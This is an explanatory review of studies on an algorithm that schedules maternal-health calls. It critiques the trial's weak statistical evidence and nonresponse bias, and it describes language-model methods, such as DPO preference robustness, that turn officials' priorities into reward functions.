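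The health results were weaker. In the first two cohorts, 30.6 per cent of the intervention group were still taking calcium after giving birth, against 24.4 per cent of the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 per cent (p = 0.098). Most of the other survey questions showed no clear difference, and with more than 20 questions, about one should pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. In the third cohort, where women were already listening more, the intervention had no significant effect.

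The lowest p-value (0.008) came from a question about the baby's birth weight. Any answer of 2.5 or more counted as correct, so the question measured how heavy the babies were, although Dasgupta and colleagues interpret it as a test of knowledge. About 99 per cent of each group said they knew the weight.

Nonresponse also affected the survey. The researchers left out women in the intervention group who hadn't answered the health worker's call, but couldn't identify the women in the control group who wouldn't have answered one. They matched the groups on the algorithm's priority score, which may not reflect willingness to answer the phone. In each group, fewer than half of the women they tried to survey responded. The women who answered both calls may simply have been more attentive to their health.

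### Rewards based on officials' priorities

The system behind all these field results gave equal weight to every woman's listening. Armman's staff wanted to favour women at higher risk, and several projects have tried to build such priorities into the reward.

Jain and colleagues simulated instructions from the manager. The one that raised listening by far the most favoured women for whom a call makes the most difference. It increased their calls by 260 per cent and their listening by 11 per cent. Officials can decide whom to put first, but the benefit to those women still depends on how they respond to a call.

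Other projects let officials state a goal in ordinary language. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) has a language model write a reward function, simulate its effects and revise it. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), Kim, Verma and colleagues instead train a smaller model to write good reward functions at the first attempt. Another language model compares pairs of candidate reward functions and estimates the probability that one suits the goal better. These judgements are unreliable because a goal like "prioritize older individuals" is vague and a reward function can only be judged by the calls it leads to. Kim and colleagues add that even human judges may answer differently at different times.

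Their method therefore shifts q against whatever the model in training currently believes, by up to

√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With ρ = 0.04, a probability of 0.6 in favour of the candidate that the model already prefers counts as 0.50, which is no evidence either way. A probability of 0.95 still counts as 0.91. In simulation, the method performed about as well as the earlier one at a much lower running cost. *Balancing Act* (2024) addresses the side effects of such rewards on other groups of women, using an explicit rule for trading one group's benefit against another's.

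These projects tested their rewards only in simulation, although some simulations used records of real women. A field trial could keep the predictions and the ranking rule fixed and randomly assign women to the old reward or the new one. Total listening would be the wrong measure of success, because the new reward is designed to give up some listening among low-risk women. Officials would have to choose the measure before the trial began, but in a programme that runs for years, their priorities might change before the trial ended.
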